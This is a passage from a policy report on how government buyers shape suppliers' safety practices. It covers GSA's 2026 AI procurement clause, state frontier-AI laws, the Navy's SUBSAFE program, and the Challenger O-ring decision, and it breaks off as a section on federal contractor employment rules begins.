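GSA received more than 75 comments on the rule over the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes the main ones. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that GSA lacked the authority to impose it across the government and that a company offering other firms' models could not be responsible for everything those models did. Nvidia objected that the publisher of an open model, which anyone can download, may never see government data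 and so could not carry out duties to protect it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products to the government, said many contractors could not guarantee a model's neutrality.

Civil-liberties groups focused on the neutrality rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn jointly objected to the "unbiased AI principles". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Will (*'Hallelujah'*, 2026) that the government should test for bias, but that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. She feared that officials might use the phrase as an excuse to reject suppliers whose answers they disliked.

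GSA released the final text at the end of September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that most of the language about "unbiased AI principles" had gone. The drafts changed as follows:

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Follow both principles; diversity, equity and inclusion given as an example of dogma | Follow both principles; example removed | Make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity; ban on partisan judgments removed |
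| Foreign AI | Banned | Use US-controlled models as much as possible | Foreign-control rules remain, with exceptions for fully open models and open-source components |
| Suspending use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for shutdown costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped, and only after notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25 percent of the order |

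The final clause still lets agencies test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought an official could still use the softer wording to pressure a supplier, but that GSA had left less room for political misuse. GSA said it had cut duplicate compliance work and made the clause more workable for commercial sellers. GSA kept the seven-day warning about weakened guardrails.

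Neither Crowell & Moring's comparison of the drafts nor Will's summary of the final clause mentions the bar on refusals. The June license covered the product as the supplier normally sells it, so an agency would have had little basis for demanding such a bar. Suppliers still can't rely solely on their usage policies, because the final clause overrides any that conflict with it, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

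The clause took effect on October 19 as a "class deviation", which lets GSA use it before completing a formal rule. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to its main catalog of pre-negotiated contracts on November 6. In late November, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) noted that formal rulemaking was still to come, so suppliers will have another chance to change the text.

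GSA gave up its unlimited license within four months, while the Pentagon kept its "any lawful use" rule. GSA had much less power over suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic had each offered their models to federal agencies for $1 in 2025, so very little immediate revenue was at risk. GSA also did not threaten to cut suppliers off from their other customers, and companies warned that they might sell to the government through other channels. In the supplier's inequality, *G* was small and *B* was close to zero. However, many of the objections concerned data, liability and open-source software, so GSA may have narrowed the license to keep commercial sellers, without changing its mind about refusals.

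### Buyers that want more information

California uses its purchasing process to identify risks before a tool reaches the public. Under state guidelines issued in 2024, following a 2023 order by Governor Gavin Newsom, bidders disclose any generative AI in the products they offer. The purchasing agency assesses the risk and consults the state's technology department about the riskier uses. A supplier unwilling to provide this information loses only the sale. The rules require officials to examine a tool but mostly let them decide which safeguards it needs.

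Cities have smaller budgets and fewer specialists, so some have pooled their efforts. The GovAI Coalition began in 2023 as a group of state and local governments, and more than 600 public organizations have joined. It wrote a standard fact sheet with 23 open-ended questions for suppliers about a tool's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. Suppliers must complete the fact sheet to join the coalition, which publishes the answers in a searchable registry. A software company has more reason to complete one fact sheet for hundreds of potential customers than to answer 23 questions for a single city.

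In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined how useful the answers were. They interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies for 60 to 90 minutes each, and collected 39 fact sheets that suppliers had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored the answers for disclosure on a three-point scale, using a rubric published by CDT, and then settled their disagreements.

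Suppliers explained the purpose of their tools much better than how well the tools worked. Of the 39 fact sheets, 16 received the top score for intended use and context. Only seven received it for training data, while ten received the middle score and 22 the lowest. One supplier wrote that it had trained its system on "tens of thousands of images" but did not say what the images showed.

The answers about performance were no better. In 21 fact sheets the supplier gave no results, though 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy. None of the suppliers that did report results had used a public dataset, so a city could not compare tools. A housing office can learn very little from a claim of 90 percent accuracy in internal testing if it doesn't know which cases the supplier tested.

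Some suppliers treated the fact sheet as an advertisement. Others had difficulty answering it. They worried that competitors could read their methods in the public registry or obtain them under public records laws. Many had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data that company had used. Requiring more disclosure would help when suppliers are reluctant to share information, but not when they don't have it.

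Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating the fact sheet as the start of a conversation, followed by independent audits, trials or testing. Some officials already use it this way. One described a supplier that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it.

The scores measure how much suppliers disclosed, not whether the disclosures were accurate. Eight of the nine supplier interviewees worked at firms with 50 people or fewer, so the results may not apply to OpenAI or Google, which publish long reports on their models. The researchers partnered with the coalition, which gave them good access. The partnership also makes their discouraging findings more credible, since a partner would have had reason to judge the fact sheet leniently.

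The findings are also relevant to the federal rules, because M-26-04 relies heavily on documents that suppliers write, much as the fact sheet does. GSA's clause goes further by allowing agencies to run their own tests, but this helps only agencies with people who know how to do so.

Governments get many AI tools without asking these questions. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed employees in seven US cities and found that cities often acquire AI outside competitive bidding. Staff can buy inexpensive software without a formal competition, accept a free tool, or find that a supplier has added AI to a product the city already uses. A fact sheet attached to bids won't cover any of these cases. A city could cover more of them by asking the questions whenever it renews a software contract, much as M-26-04 advises federal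 agencies to add its requirements before extending a contract.

### State laws that apply whoever the customer is

A purchase condition covers only the buyer's own purchases, and a supplier can avoid it by not selling to that buyer. California, New York and Illinois, however, have passed laws that bind large AI developers regardless of who their customers are.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These incidents include some dangerous behavior by the model itself, most of which GSA's March definition would not have covered. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

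New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must report critical incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). In November the state's attorney general announced a unit to lead enforcement, according to Crowell & Moring. Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. An audit addresses the weakness Kuehnert and colleagues found, because someone other than the supplier checks the claims.

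These laws let developers choose most of their own safeguards. A company can comply with SB 53 more easily by publishing a modest plan and following it than by promising a great deal. The law's main contribution is to make these promises public and enforceable, which usage policies and fact sheets don't do for people outside the contract.

SB 53 also makes two allowances for the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, so a developer's plan need not treat a lawful military operation as a danger to prevent. And the law does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If a classified contract forbade a supplier to disclose an incident, for example, the contract would override the state's reporting rule. Neither allowance exempts a company merely because it sells to the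 Pentagon. The New York and Illinois laws may not make the same allowances.

The exception for federal contracts lets an agency override part of California's rules for one supplier by writing a conflicting term into a contract. Overriding the rules for everyone would require Congress to pass a law. The exception covers only strict conflicts, so a company that can obey both the contract and the state law, even at some expense, has to obey both.

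### One model, two customers

Suppose a company sells the same model to a federal agency for $20 million a year and to a state government for $12 million. The federal contract contains the March draft's ban on refusals. The state's contract requires the model to refuse to guess a person's medical conditions from their shopping. Federal investigators want to make such guesses to look for disability fraud, and in this example the law allows it.

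If the company blocks these requests with a filter outside the model, it can comply with both contracts by leaving the filter on for the state and turning it off for the federal agency. Testing and maintaining both configurations costs perhaps $1 million a year, which is small compared with the $32 million in sales the company keeps. Large developers already sell separate versions, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov.

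A refusal trained into the model costs more to vary between customers. The March draft would not have required retraining, but the agency could still decline to renew a contract for a model that didn't do the work. Suppose a second trained model would cost $25 million a year to build, test and update. That is more than the federal contract brings in, so the company would do better to give up the contract than to maintain two models.

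The company could spend less by removing the refusal from its only model and using a filter to block the requests for everyone except the federal agency. If that costs $3 million a year, the company keeps both contracts and has $29 million left, compared with $7 million if it trains two models and $12 million if it drops the federal agency. But every other customer would then depend on a filter that someone might misconfigure or switch off, instead of on the model's own refusal. One buyer would change the safeguards for all the others, under a clause that explicitly does not require retraining.

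If the state's requirement were instead a law covering every customer, selling a separate federal version would break it unless the law made an exception. But the company would also have a better defense against the federal clause, which barred only refusals based on the supplier's "discretionary policies". A refusal that state law requires is not discretionary. The state's purchase condition gives the company no such defense, because it covers only the copy the state buys.

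SB 53 falls between these cases because it enforces safeguards that a company has chosen for itself. If a company promised in its published plan to use a particular filter on every version of its model, turning the filter off for a federal agency could violate the plan. The company could argue that the federal contract strictly conflicted with state law, or it could disclose the exception in a revised plan, so the public would at least know that the federal version had weaker safeguards.

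## The US Navy's submarine safety program since 1963

USS Thresher, the first of a new class of American nuclear submarines, sank on April 10, 1963, during a deep test dive off the northeastern coast of the United States. All 129 people aboard died, including 17 civilians. Within two months the Navy had created SUBSAFE, a safety program whose rules it writes into its contracts for building and repairing submarines. The Navy is the builders' only customer for nuclear submarines, so SUBSAFE is a clear case of a sole buyer raising its suppliers' safety norms.

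### What the Thresher inquiry found

The Navy has never established exactly why Thresher sank. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress what the Navy thinks happened. A pipe joint failed and water flooded the engine room, where the crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the flooding. Salt spray shorted out electrical components, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing compressed air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air froze inside the pipes and choked the flow.

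Thresher had about 3,000 pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure that were sealed with melted silver alloy instead of welded. During the submarine's last shipyard stay, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of the older joints, on condition that the work did not delay the vessel. Fourteen percent, about 20 joints, were substandard. If the rest were similar, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 bad joints.

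According to testimony summarized by the U.S. Naval Institute, the testing stopped there because many senior officers believed that a joint which had survived more than 40 trips to full depth was sound, and because more testing would have kept the submarine in the yard. But joints on other submarines had failed after passing pressure tests, and a joint that has survived 40 dives can still fail on the next one.

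Before Thresher sank, the Navy had tested its submarines' ballast systems only at shallow depth and for a few seconds at a time. After the sinking, the court of inquiry ordered a longer test on Tinosa, a sister ship, and ice blocked the air there too. The shipyard's records were so poor that the court had difficulty working out which of Thresher's joints had been pressure-tested.

The U.S. Navy's record of the inquiry includes a draft presentation dated March 25, 1963, 16 days before Thresher sank, about tests in which the Navy had set off underwater explosions near the submarine. The presentation attributed many of the resulting faults to "poor workmanship, installation errors, inadequate inspections" and similar lapses. An officer testified that the Navy could have written much the same about other submarines it had tested.

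The Navy owned the shipyard that had just overhauled Thresher, and its officers had accepted untested joints to save time. Any remedy therefore had to bind the Navy as well as its private contractors.

A volunteer research team that sued for the inquiry's records doubts there was major flooding, partly because the escort ship's crew did not hear it. Writing for the U.S. Naval Institute (2023), the team suggests that smaller leaks made the submarine too heavy. The Navy stands by the court's conclusions, according to The Independent. In both accounts, the ballast system failed when the crew needed it, and bad joints may have let the water in.

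### How SUBSAFE works

SUBSAFE aims to keep water out of the submarine and to let it surface if water gets in. Other programs cover fire, weapons and reactor safety. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that this narrow scope makes SUBSAFE practical, because the most demanding rules apply only to the parts that serve those two aims. The Navy marks these parts on diagrams for each submarine.

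A valve that admits seawater to a cooling system would fall within the program. It would go through these steps:

1. The contract specifies the valve's design, material and tests. Only organizations that the Navy has evaluated and authorized may do the work.
2. Staff check the material on arrival and keep track of it through storage and installation, so they can show that the metal in the submarine is the metal the contract called for.
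3. Qualified workers install the valve, record what they did and sign for it. Inspectors test the result.
4. These records become "objective quality evidence", meaning statements of fact about quality that rest on observations, measurements or tests and that someone else can verify. Without them the Navy will not certify the work, however good it is. Estimates of the probability of failure do not count.
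5. The shipbuilder and the Navy office that supervises it each state in writing that the work complies. Auditors check a sample of the records and the installed equipment.
6. A senior Navy official reviews the whole package and decides whether the submarine may begin sea trials. After the trials, a second review decides whether it may operate without restriction.
7. Anyone who later works on the valve must document the job and restore the valve to its certified condition. Periodic inspections look for wear.

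The Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. It also requires a report to headquarters within 24 hours of any significant problem in meeting the rules, including an initial account of the cause.

### Separating safety from cost and schedule

SUBSAFE divides authority among three offices. A program manager is responsible for a submarine's cost, schedule and quality. A separate technical authority sets the engineering standards and decides which designs are acceptable, and the manager can choose only from those. A safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE and audits everyone's compliance, including the other two offices'. Any of the three can halt certification until its objection is resolved.

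Suppose a valve arrives late, and a manager could save three weeks by installing a spare with incomplete paperwork. The manager can't approve the spare and must send the request to the technical authority, whose engineers don't have to answer for the delay. They can grant an exception, but they must identify the risk and take responsibility for accepting it. In 1963, by contrast, the people who decided how many of Thresher's joints to test were also worrying about when the submarine would leave the yard.

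Leveson adds that the arrangement works only because the Navy's leaders support it when managers complain that the rules will make a submarine late. Standards slipped even with that support, and by the mid-1980s audits and a series of incidents had raised doubts about the quality of SUBSAFE work. Sullivan told Congress that a review by senior experts had found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success" and that people had begun to treat requirements as goals.

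Until 1986, the auditors examined only individual submarines. The Navy then also began auditing the organizations that do the work, from contractors to its own headquarters, every two years. A typical team has 20 to 30 members, about 80 percent of them from other SUBSAFE facilities. These members know the work well and take what they learn back to their own workplaces.

### Why the Navy wanted safer submarines

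The Navy's own sailors would die if a submarine flooded, and the Navy would lose a warship. Some of the contractors' employees share the danger, because designers and senior managers routinely go along on sea trials. Everyone at headquarters who works on SUBSAFE also attends annual training about Thresher that includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

The Navy could also tell suppliers precisely what to change. Investigators could not prove which of Thresher's joints had failed, but they could measure joints of the same type and reproduce the ballast failure on Tinosa. A buyer that can trace an accident to a kind of part can write a specification for it much more easily than for a danger that nobody can measure.

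Shipbuilders had little reason to resist. The government business at risk, *G* in the supplier's inequality, was nearly all of their business. They could also include the cost of extra inspections in their prices, so the Navy paid much of the cost of agreeing.

### Submarine losses before and after 1963

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, including Thresher, an average of one every three years. (Leveson counts 15.) In the next 40 years, up to Sullivan's testimony, it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Sullivan said the Navy had not certified Scorpion under SUBSAFE and had never lost a submarine that it had certified.

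Scorpion was due for its SUBSAFE inspections during an overhaul in 1967. Under Cold War pressure to get submarines back to sea, the chief of naval operations approved a shorter overhaul and postponed the inspections. SUBSAFE's higher standards had added to that pressure by making some parts scarce, including seawater piping. The Navy, as the dominant buyer, had waived its own rule, which no supplier could have done.

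The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that certification would have saved Scorpion. Sullivan testified that the submarine was probably lost for reasons SUBSAFE would not have addressed. Leveson thinks the most likely cause was one of its own torpedoes exploding. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Scorpion VI (SSN-589)*, the Navy's official history of the vessel, calls the cause a mystery.

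The fall in losses is also less conclusive than it looks. Thirteen of the 16 earlier losses came before the end of the Second World War, when submarines were very different machines. Including Thresher also inflates the earlier rate, since the Navy started the program because of that sinking. (A town that installs a traffic light right after a bad crash will tend to see fewer crashes whether or not the light helps.)

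A rough calculation shows how much the choice of comparison matters. If losses happen independently at a steady average rate, with *m* expected over 40 years, the chance of no more than one loss is e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*).

| Earlier losses used for comparison | Average rate | Expected in 40 years (*m*) | Chance of one or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16, 1915–1963 | One every 3 years | 13.3 | About 1 in 43,000 |
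| The 3 after 1945, with Thresher | One every 6 years | 6.7 | About 1 in 100 |
| The 2 after 1945, without Thresher | One every 9 years | 4.4 | About 1 in 16 |

Luck is an unlikely explanation even in the last row, but it isn't absurd. If the danger did fall, SUBSAFE may not be the only cause. After Thresher sank, the Navy also approved a way to keep driving a submarine toward the surface after its reactor shuts down, and set safe speeds for different depths.

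More direct evidence comes from 2005, when USS San Francisco ran head-on into an underwater mountain, killing one crew member and crushing the front of the vessel. But the pressure hull held, the emergency ballast system worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power. These are the abilities SUBSAFE protects. Most of the people who credit the program for this outcome work in it, and one survival can't show what would have happened without it, but the systems that failed on Thresher did work this time.

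### The falsified steel tests

In 2017 a metallurgist in line to take over the laboratory of a steel foundry in Tacoma, Washington, noticed suspicious test results. The foundry made castings for submarine hulls, and the Navy required its steel to be tough enough to survive a collision like San Francisco's. Elaine Thomas, the head of the laboratory, had been recording passes for steel that had failed. She told investigators she may have done so because the Navy tested toughness at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit, which she considered "a stupid requirement" (Johnson, 2020, *Feds: Tacoma foundry made subpar steel for Navy submarines*).

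Thomas falsified test results for more than 240 productions of steel over 32 years, about half of the castings the foundry made for the Navy, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). The fraud affected 30 submarines. Prosecutors did not allege that any part had failed, but the judge said at sentencing that "we don't know the full ramifications of this fraud" (Naval Today).

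Hull castings are central to SUBSAFE's purpose, yet decades of oversight did not expose the fraud. The foundry appeared to comply because it supplied measurements certified by a qualified person, as the program requires. The original results were different, but they stayed in the company's files. Investigators established the extent of the fraud by comparing those files with the results Thomas had certified. An auditor could have made the same comparison or retested some of the steel. SUBSAFE auditors start by assuming that an organization complies, which encourages cooperation but makes a deliberate lie harder to catch.

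Bradken, which had acquired the foundry in 2008, told the Navy about the discrepancies but then suggested fraud had not caused them. It later admitted these misleading statements had hindered the Navy's investigation, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). Prosecutors found no evidence that Bradken's managers had known of the fraud before May 2017.

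The company paid $10.9 million and accepted responsibility under an agreement that would let it avoid a conviction if it reformed. Thomas pleaded guilty and received 30 months in prison and a $50,000 fine. By then the Navy had spent nearly $14 million, more than the company paid, on assessing the parts and the danger to its submarines. That spending included 50,000 hours of engineering work.

The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* left federal agencies free to ban Bradken from new contracts. The Navy instead signed a compliance agreement that let the company keep supplying castings, according to its parent company, Hitachi Construction Machinery (*Our sub-subsidiary has reached a global resolution*, 2020). Bradken was the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength cast steel for submarines, and a ban could have delayed new vessels and repairs. The wider industry had little spare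 capacity. Admiral Bill Houston, head of the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, later said that "too much of the shipbuilding industry" had disappeared when submarine construction nearly stopped after the Cold War (*Navy Needs Industry All In On 3D Printing Parts For Subs*).

The Navy therefore had good reason to reform the supplier rather than replace it. Bradken changed the foundry's management, created jobs to oversee testing and installed a laboratory record system with controls against fraud. It also agreed to publish a detailed account of its failures in a trade magazine for other foundries.

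## NASA, Morton Thiokol and the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets, whose motors were made by Morton Thiokol. The evening before, Thiokol had advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather, but it withdrew the advice that night after NASA officials challenged it. The Navy had used its monopsony power to make submarine builders more careful, but NASA, the only customer for the shuttle's motors, helped to remove a safety objection that its supplier had raised.

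### The seals and the cold

Each motor reached the launch site in four segments, so a shuttle with two motors had six joints of the type that failed on Challenger. Each joint was sealed by a primary rubber O-ring and a secondary one behind it. When the motor ignited, gas pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap and close it. But the pressure also bent the joint open, which could leave the secondary ring too loose to seal, so it was a dependable backup only for a fraction of a second. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialized in the seals, was comfortable relying on it only for the first 170 milliseconds.

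Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Boisjoly compared sealing the gap with a cold ring to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the primary ring moved too slowly, gas could still be leaking past it when the secondary ring was no longer a useful backup.

The engineers' main evidence came from a launch in January 1985. They calculated that the O-rings had been at 53°F, the lowest temperature of any flight. Soot had blackened the grease behind the primary ring almost a third of the way around one joint. But a launch at 75°F had also left soot, though less of it. The forecast air temperature for Challenger's launch was about 26°F.

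### The teleconference of January 27

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the discussion from testimony. The main call, which began at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, linked Thiokol's plant with the launch site in Florida and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the motor contract. After the engineers presented their data, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster program, supported him.

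Marshall's managers had some reasonable objections. The leak at 75°F suggested that temperature was not the whole explanation, and Boisjoly had no measurements showing how much the risk rose in the cold. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, pointed to two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in an actual joint. He also objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and said the limit might prevent NASA from launching until April.

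George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not recommend launching over the company's objection. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, as long as it maintained its objection.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about 30. Jerry Mason, the senior executive at the plant, said they needed to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson again argued against launching, using photographs and a sketch of the joint. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room spoke in favor of launching. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch.

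Thiokol's managers reasoned that a primary O-ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst previous case and still seal, and that the secondary O-ring would seal if the primary failed. This did not address the engineers' main worry, which was how long the primary O-ring would take to seal.

When Kilminster read the new recommendation at about 11 p.m., a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke up. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard that Thiokol had first advised against launching. The launch director later testified that he would have waited if he had known. However, the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found no evidence that telling senior managers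 would have changed the outcome.

### From proving safety to proving danger

Before a launch, Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its motors were ready. Lund testified that on January 27 "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he noticed the reversal only days later. Boisjoly described the same change.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is incomplete. The lack of good data on cold O-rings would normally have been a reason to wait, but with the burden reversed it became a reason to launch, because the engineers couldn't prove that a seal would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible, since five of Challenger's six joints held.

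Suppose each joint has a one-in-six chance of failing in cold weather, independently of the others. Two tests of a single joint would then both succeed 69 percent of the time (5/6 × 5/6). But the chance that at least one of six joints fails is 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67 percent. An engineer could therefore see no failures in two tests even though the shuttle would probably be lost.

A customer can question a supplier's number without making the supplier prove that disaster is certain. Marshall was right that 53°F was the coldest temperature yet flown, not a measured limit. McDonald could see why NASA disputed that figure, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which he understood the motor to be qualified.

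### Thiokol's commercial position

Thiokol had been the only supplier of shuttle motors since 1973. Analysts estimated that its NASA business brought in $300 million to $400 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast*. Two weeks before the launch, NASA and Thiokol began negotiating a third production order. It would cover 120 to 180 motors, according to GAO's *NASA's Procurement of Solid Rocket Booster Motors* (1986), a report by Congress's audit agency.

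NASA was also looking for a second supplier. On January 21, a week before the launch, it sent its terms to four rival firms. The terms favored Thiokol, which would get at least half of the fourth order, while any rival would have to pay for its own factory and testing. A Thiokol spokesman said a competitor would need at least five years to start taking business away, and he disputed that the negotiations had influenced the launch recommendation. But a NASA official told the Los Angeles Times that the prospect of competition had already helped lower Thiokol's price.

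The existing contract mainly rewarded low costs. For work done before the accident, Thiokol earned $6.9 million in incentive fees for saving money and $2.4 million for motors that performed successfully, according to GAO's *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988). The performance fee gave Thiokol a modest reason to avoid a doubtful launch, because the company earned it only after every motor in a batch of seven or eight sets had flown successfully.

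An accident would also hurt Thiokol's business far more than annoying its customer would. Suppose its managers expected that opposing the launch would cost $2 million in worse contract terms, and that an accident would cost $500 million. Approving the launch would make financial sense only if they put the chance of an accident below 1 in 250. Commercial pressure can therefore explain the reversal only if the managers already believed that the seals would almost certainly hold.

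### How damaged seals became normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed such confidence to a process she called the "normalization of deviance". Engineers find that a part is not behaving as designed, but the flight succeeds, so they accept that much damage and judge the next problem against the looser standard. In her account, NASA and Thiokol managers mostly followed their organizations' rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

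In 1977 a test showed that pressure opened the booster joint instead of closing it. Engineers at the customer, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wanted a safer design, and one of their memos called Thiokol's defense of the joint "completely unacceptable". Thiokol, the supplier, thought the problem was minor and resisted a redesign, and Marshall's management let the design stand.

The designers had expected hot gas would never touch the O-rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inches. The Rogers Commission found that NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable as more of it appeared. In 1982 Marshall stopped counting the secondary ring as a reliable backup. In 1985 NASA made the seal problem a formal constraint on launches, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row.

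Some people at Thiokol had not accepted the damage as normal. In a memo that the Online Ethics Center reproduces, Boisjoly warned months before the accident that without urgent work on the joint "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight". The House Committee on Science and Technology traced the accident more to years of poor technical decisions than to poor communication on the night before the launch.

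### Which explanation fits the reversal?

Vaughan's account explains why Marshall found the advice so surprising, and why Thiokol's managers could believe that launching was safe. It explains less well why the managers changed their minds that night, because the same people, with the same history, had just recommended a delay. They heard little new evidence in the next half hour, but they had heard their customer's reaction. The Rogers Commission concluded that they reversed themselves "in order to accommodate a major customer".

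Thiokol's managers may have wanted to please NASA without fearing for a particular contract. Lund said that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed, which sounds like deference to another expert. Mason said that Marshall's remarks made little difference to him. Both men had reason to play down commercial motives, so their testimony can't settle whether those motives influenced them.

Several kinds of evidence could help to separate the two explanations:

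- Notes or messages from the private discussion that mentioned the contract would favor commercial pressure. In the testimony that the commission quoted, the managers talked about seals.
- Earlier disputes would show whether Thiokol stood firm when it had no order to negotiate. But Lund said he had never faced such a challenge from Marshall before, so there may be no good comparison.
- The views of people with no stake in Thiokol's revenue would show how widely experts accepted the damage. Hardy said that the Marshall advisers he consulted agreed with his reading of the data. This favors Vaughan, although Marshall was under pressure to keep to NASA's launch schedule.

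There is strong evidence that Thiokol gave in to its customer, NASA, but only circumstantial evidence that the contract talks were the reason. NASA's lawyers took that possibility seriously. When they considered suing Thiokol, they expected that the company might accuse NASA of using "economic duress" to get the launch recommendation.

### The engineers who testified

In February 1986, Boisjoly and McDonald told the commission about the reversal. Thiokol then demoted McDonald and kept Boisjoly away from NASA and the redesign of the seals. William Rogers, the commission's chairman, publicly rebuked the company. Representative Edward Markey introduced a resolution that threatened to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts over its treatment of the engineers.

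Thiokol backed down and put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. By June he was appearing before the House committee as director of the company's motor verification task force. The threat of lost government business had helped to protect him, although the same threat may have helped to silence the objection he and other engineers made in January.

Congress could make Thiokol restore a job title, but it did less to protect Boisjoly from his colleagues, who shunned him. He went on leave that summer and never returned. A court later dismissed his lawsuits against the company.

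### What Thiokol paid

NASA settled with Thiokol rather than try to prove in court that the joint violated the contract, partly because a long case might have delayed the space program. Thiokol accepted a $10 million cut in its fee, and in return NASA agreed not to formally find the company responsible. NASA also reimbursed about $505 million of redesign and recovery work but paid no profit on it.

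| | Before the accident | Restructured contract, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost of the work | $594.1 million | $1,367 million |
| Maximum fee | $84.4 million | $86 million |
| Maximum fee as a share of cost | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| Main basis for extra fees | Keeping costs down | NASA's ratings of quality, timeliness and cost control |

Thiokol could therefore earn slightly more in total after the accident than before it, but for more than twice as much work. The profit it was not paid on the redesign was probably larger than the $10 million. NASA paid a fee of about 6.2 percent on other work soon after the accident, and at that rate Thiokol would have earned about $31 million on the redesign. Time's *Space Out of Court Settlement* reported that the company also agreed to pay 60 percent of the settlements with four of the crew's families.

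NASA still had no other source of motors. It chose Lockheed in 1989 to build a replacement, but Congress canceled that project in 1993. SpaceNews reported that Thiokol's successor was still the supplier when NASA extended its contract to 2007. GAO had warned in 1986 that a sole supplier may lack the incentive to fix safety problems.

### NASA's safety office and the loss of Columbia

On the commission's advice, NASA created a safety office that reported directly to the head of the agency. The House committee approved of the office but found its duties unclear. The committee wanted the office's chief to have the power to stop a launch, and to halt mission planning if schedule pressure made missions unsafe.

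On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, and seven more astronauts died. Foam from the fuel tank had hit its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and managers treated it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. The board that investigated the accident found that the engineers had again been expected to prove the situation was unsafe.

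The board also found that the safety office had too little independence in practice. Its chief reported to the top of NASA, but the office had no direct authority over the safety staff at the space centers, who got much of their funding from the programs they were supposed to check. The board's model was the Navy's submarine program, which had a separate technical authority that could refuse a manager's request. It recommended that NASA set up a similar authority, with its own funding and sole power to waive technical requirements.

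## Equal employment rules for federal contractors, 1965 to 2025

NASA and the Navy each relied on a few specialized suppliers, too few for a statistical comparison. The federal government's rules on contractors' hiring covered many thousands of firms for almost 60 years, and firms often gained or lost contracts. Economists could therefore test whether a purchase condition changed what suppliers did, and whether the change lasted. The rules concerned employment rather than safety, so only some of the findings are likely to apply to AI.

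### What the government required

President Lyndon B. Johnson issued Executive Order 11246 in September 1965. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 had already banned discrimination at all but the smallest private firms. Johnson's order went further by requiring firms that sold to the federal government to take "affirmative action", meaning active steps to ensure they hired and treated people fairly. The order covered race, creed, color and national origin, and a 1967 amendment added sex.

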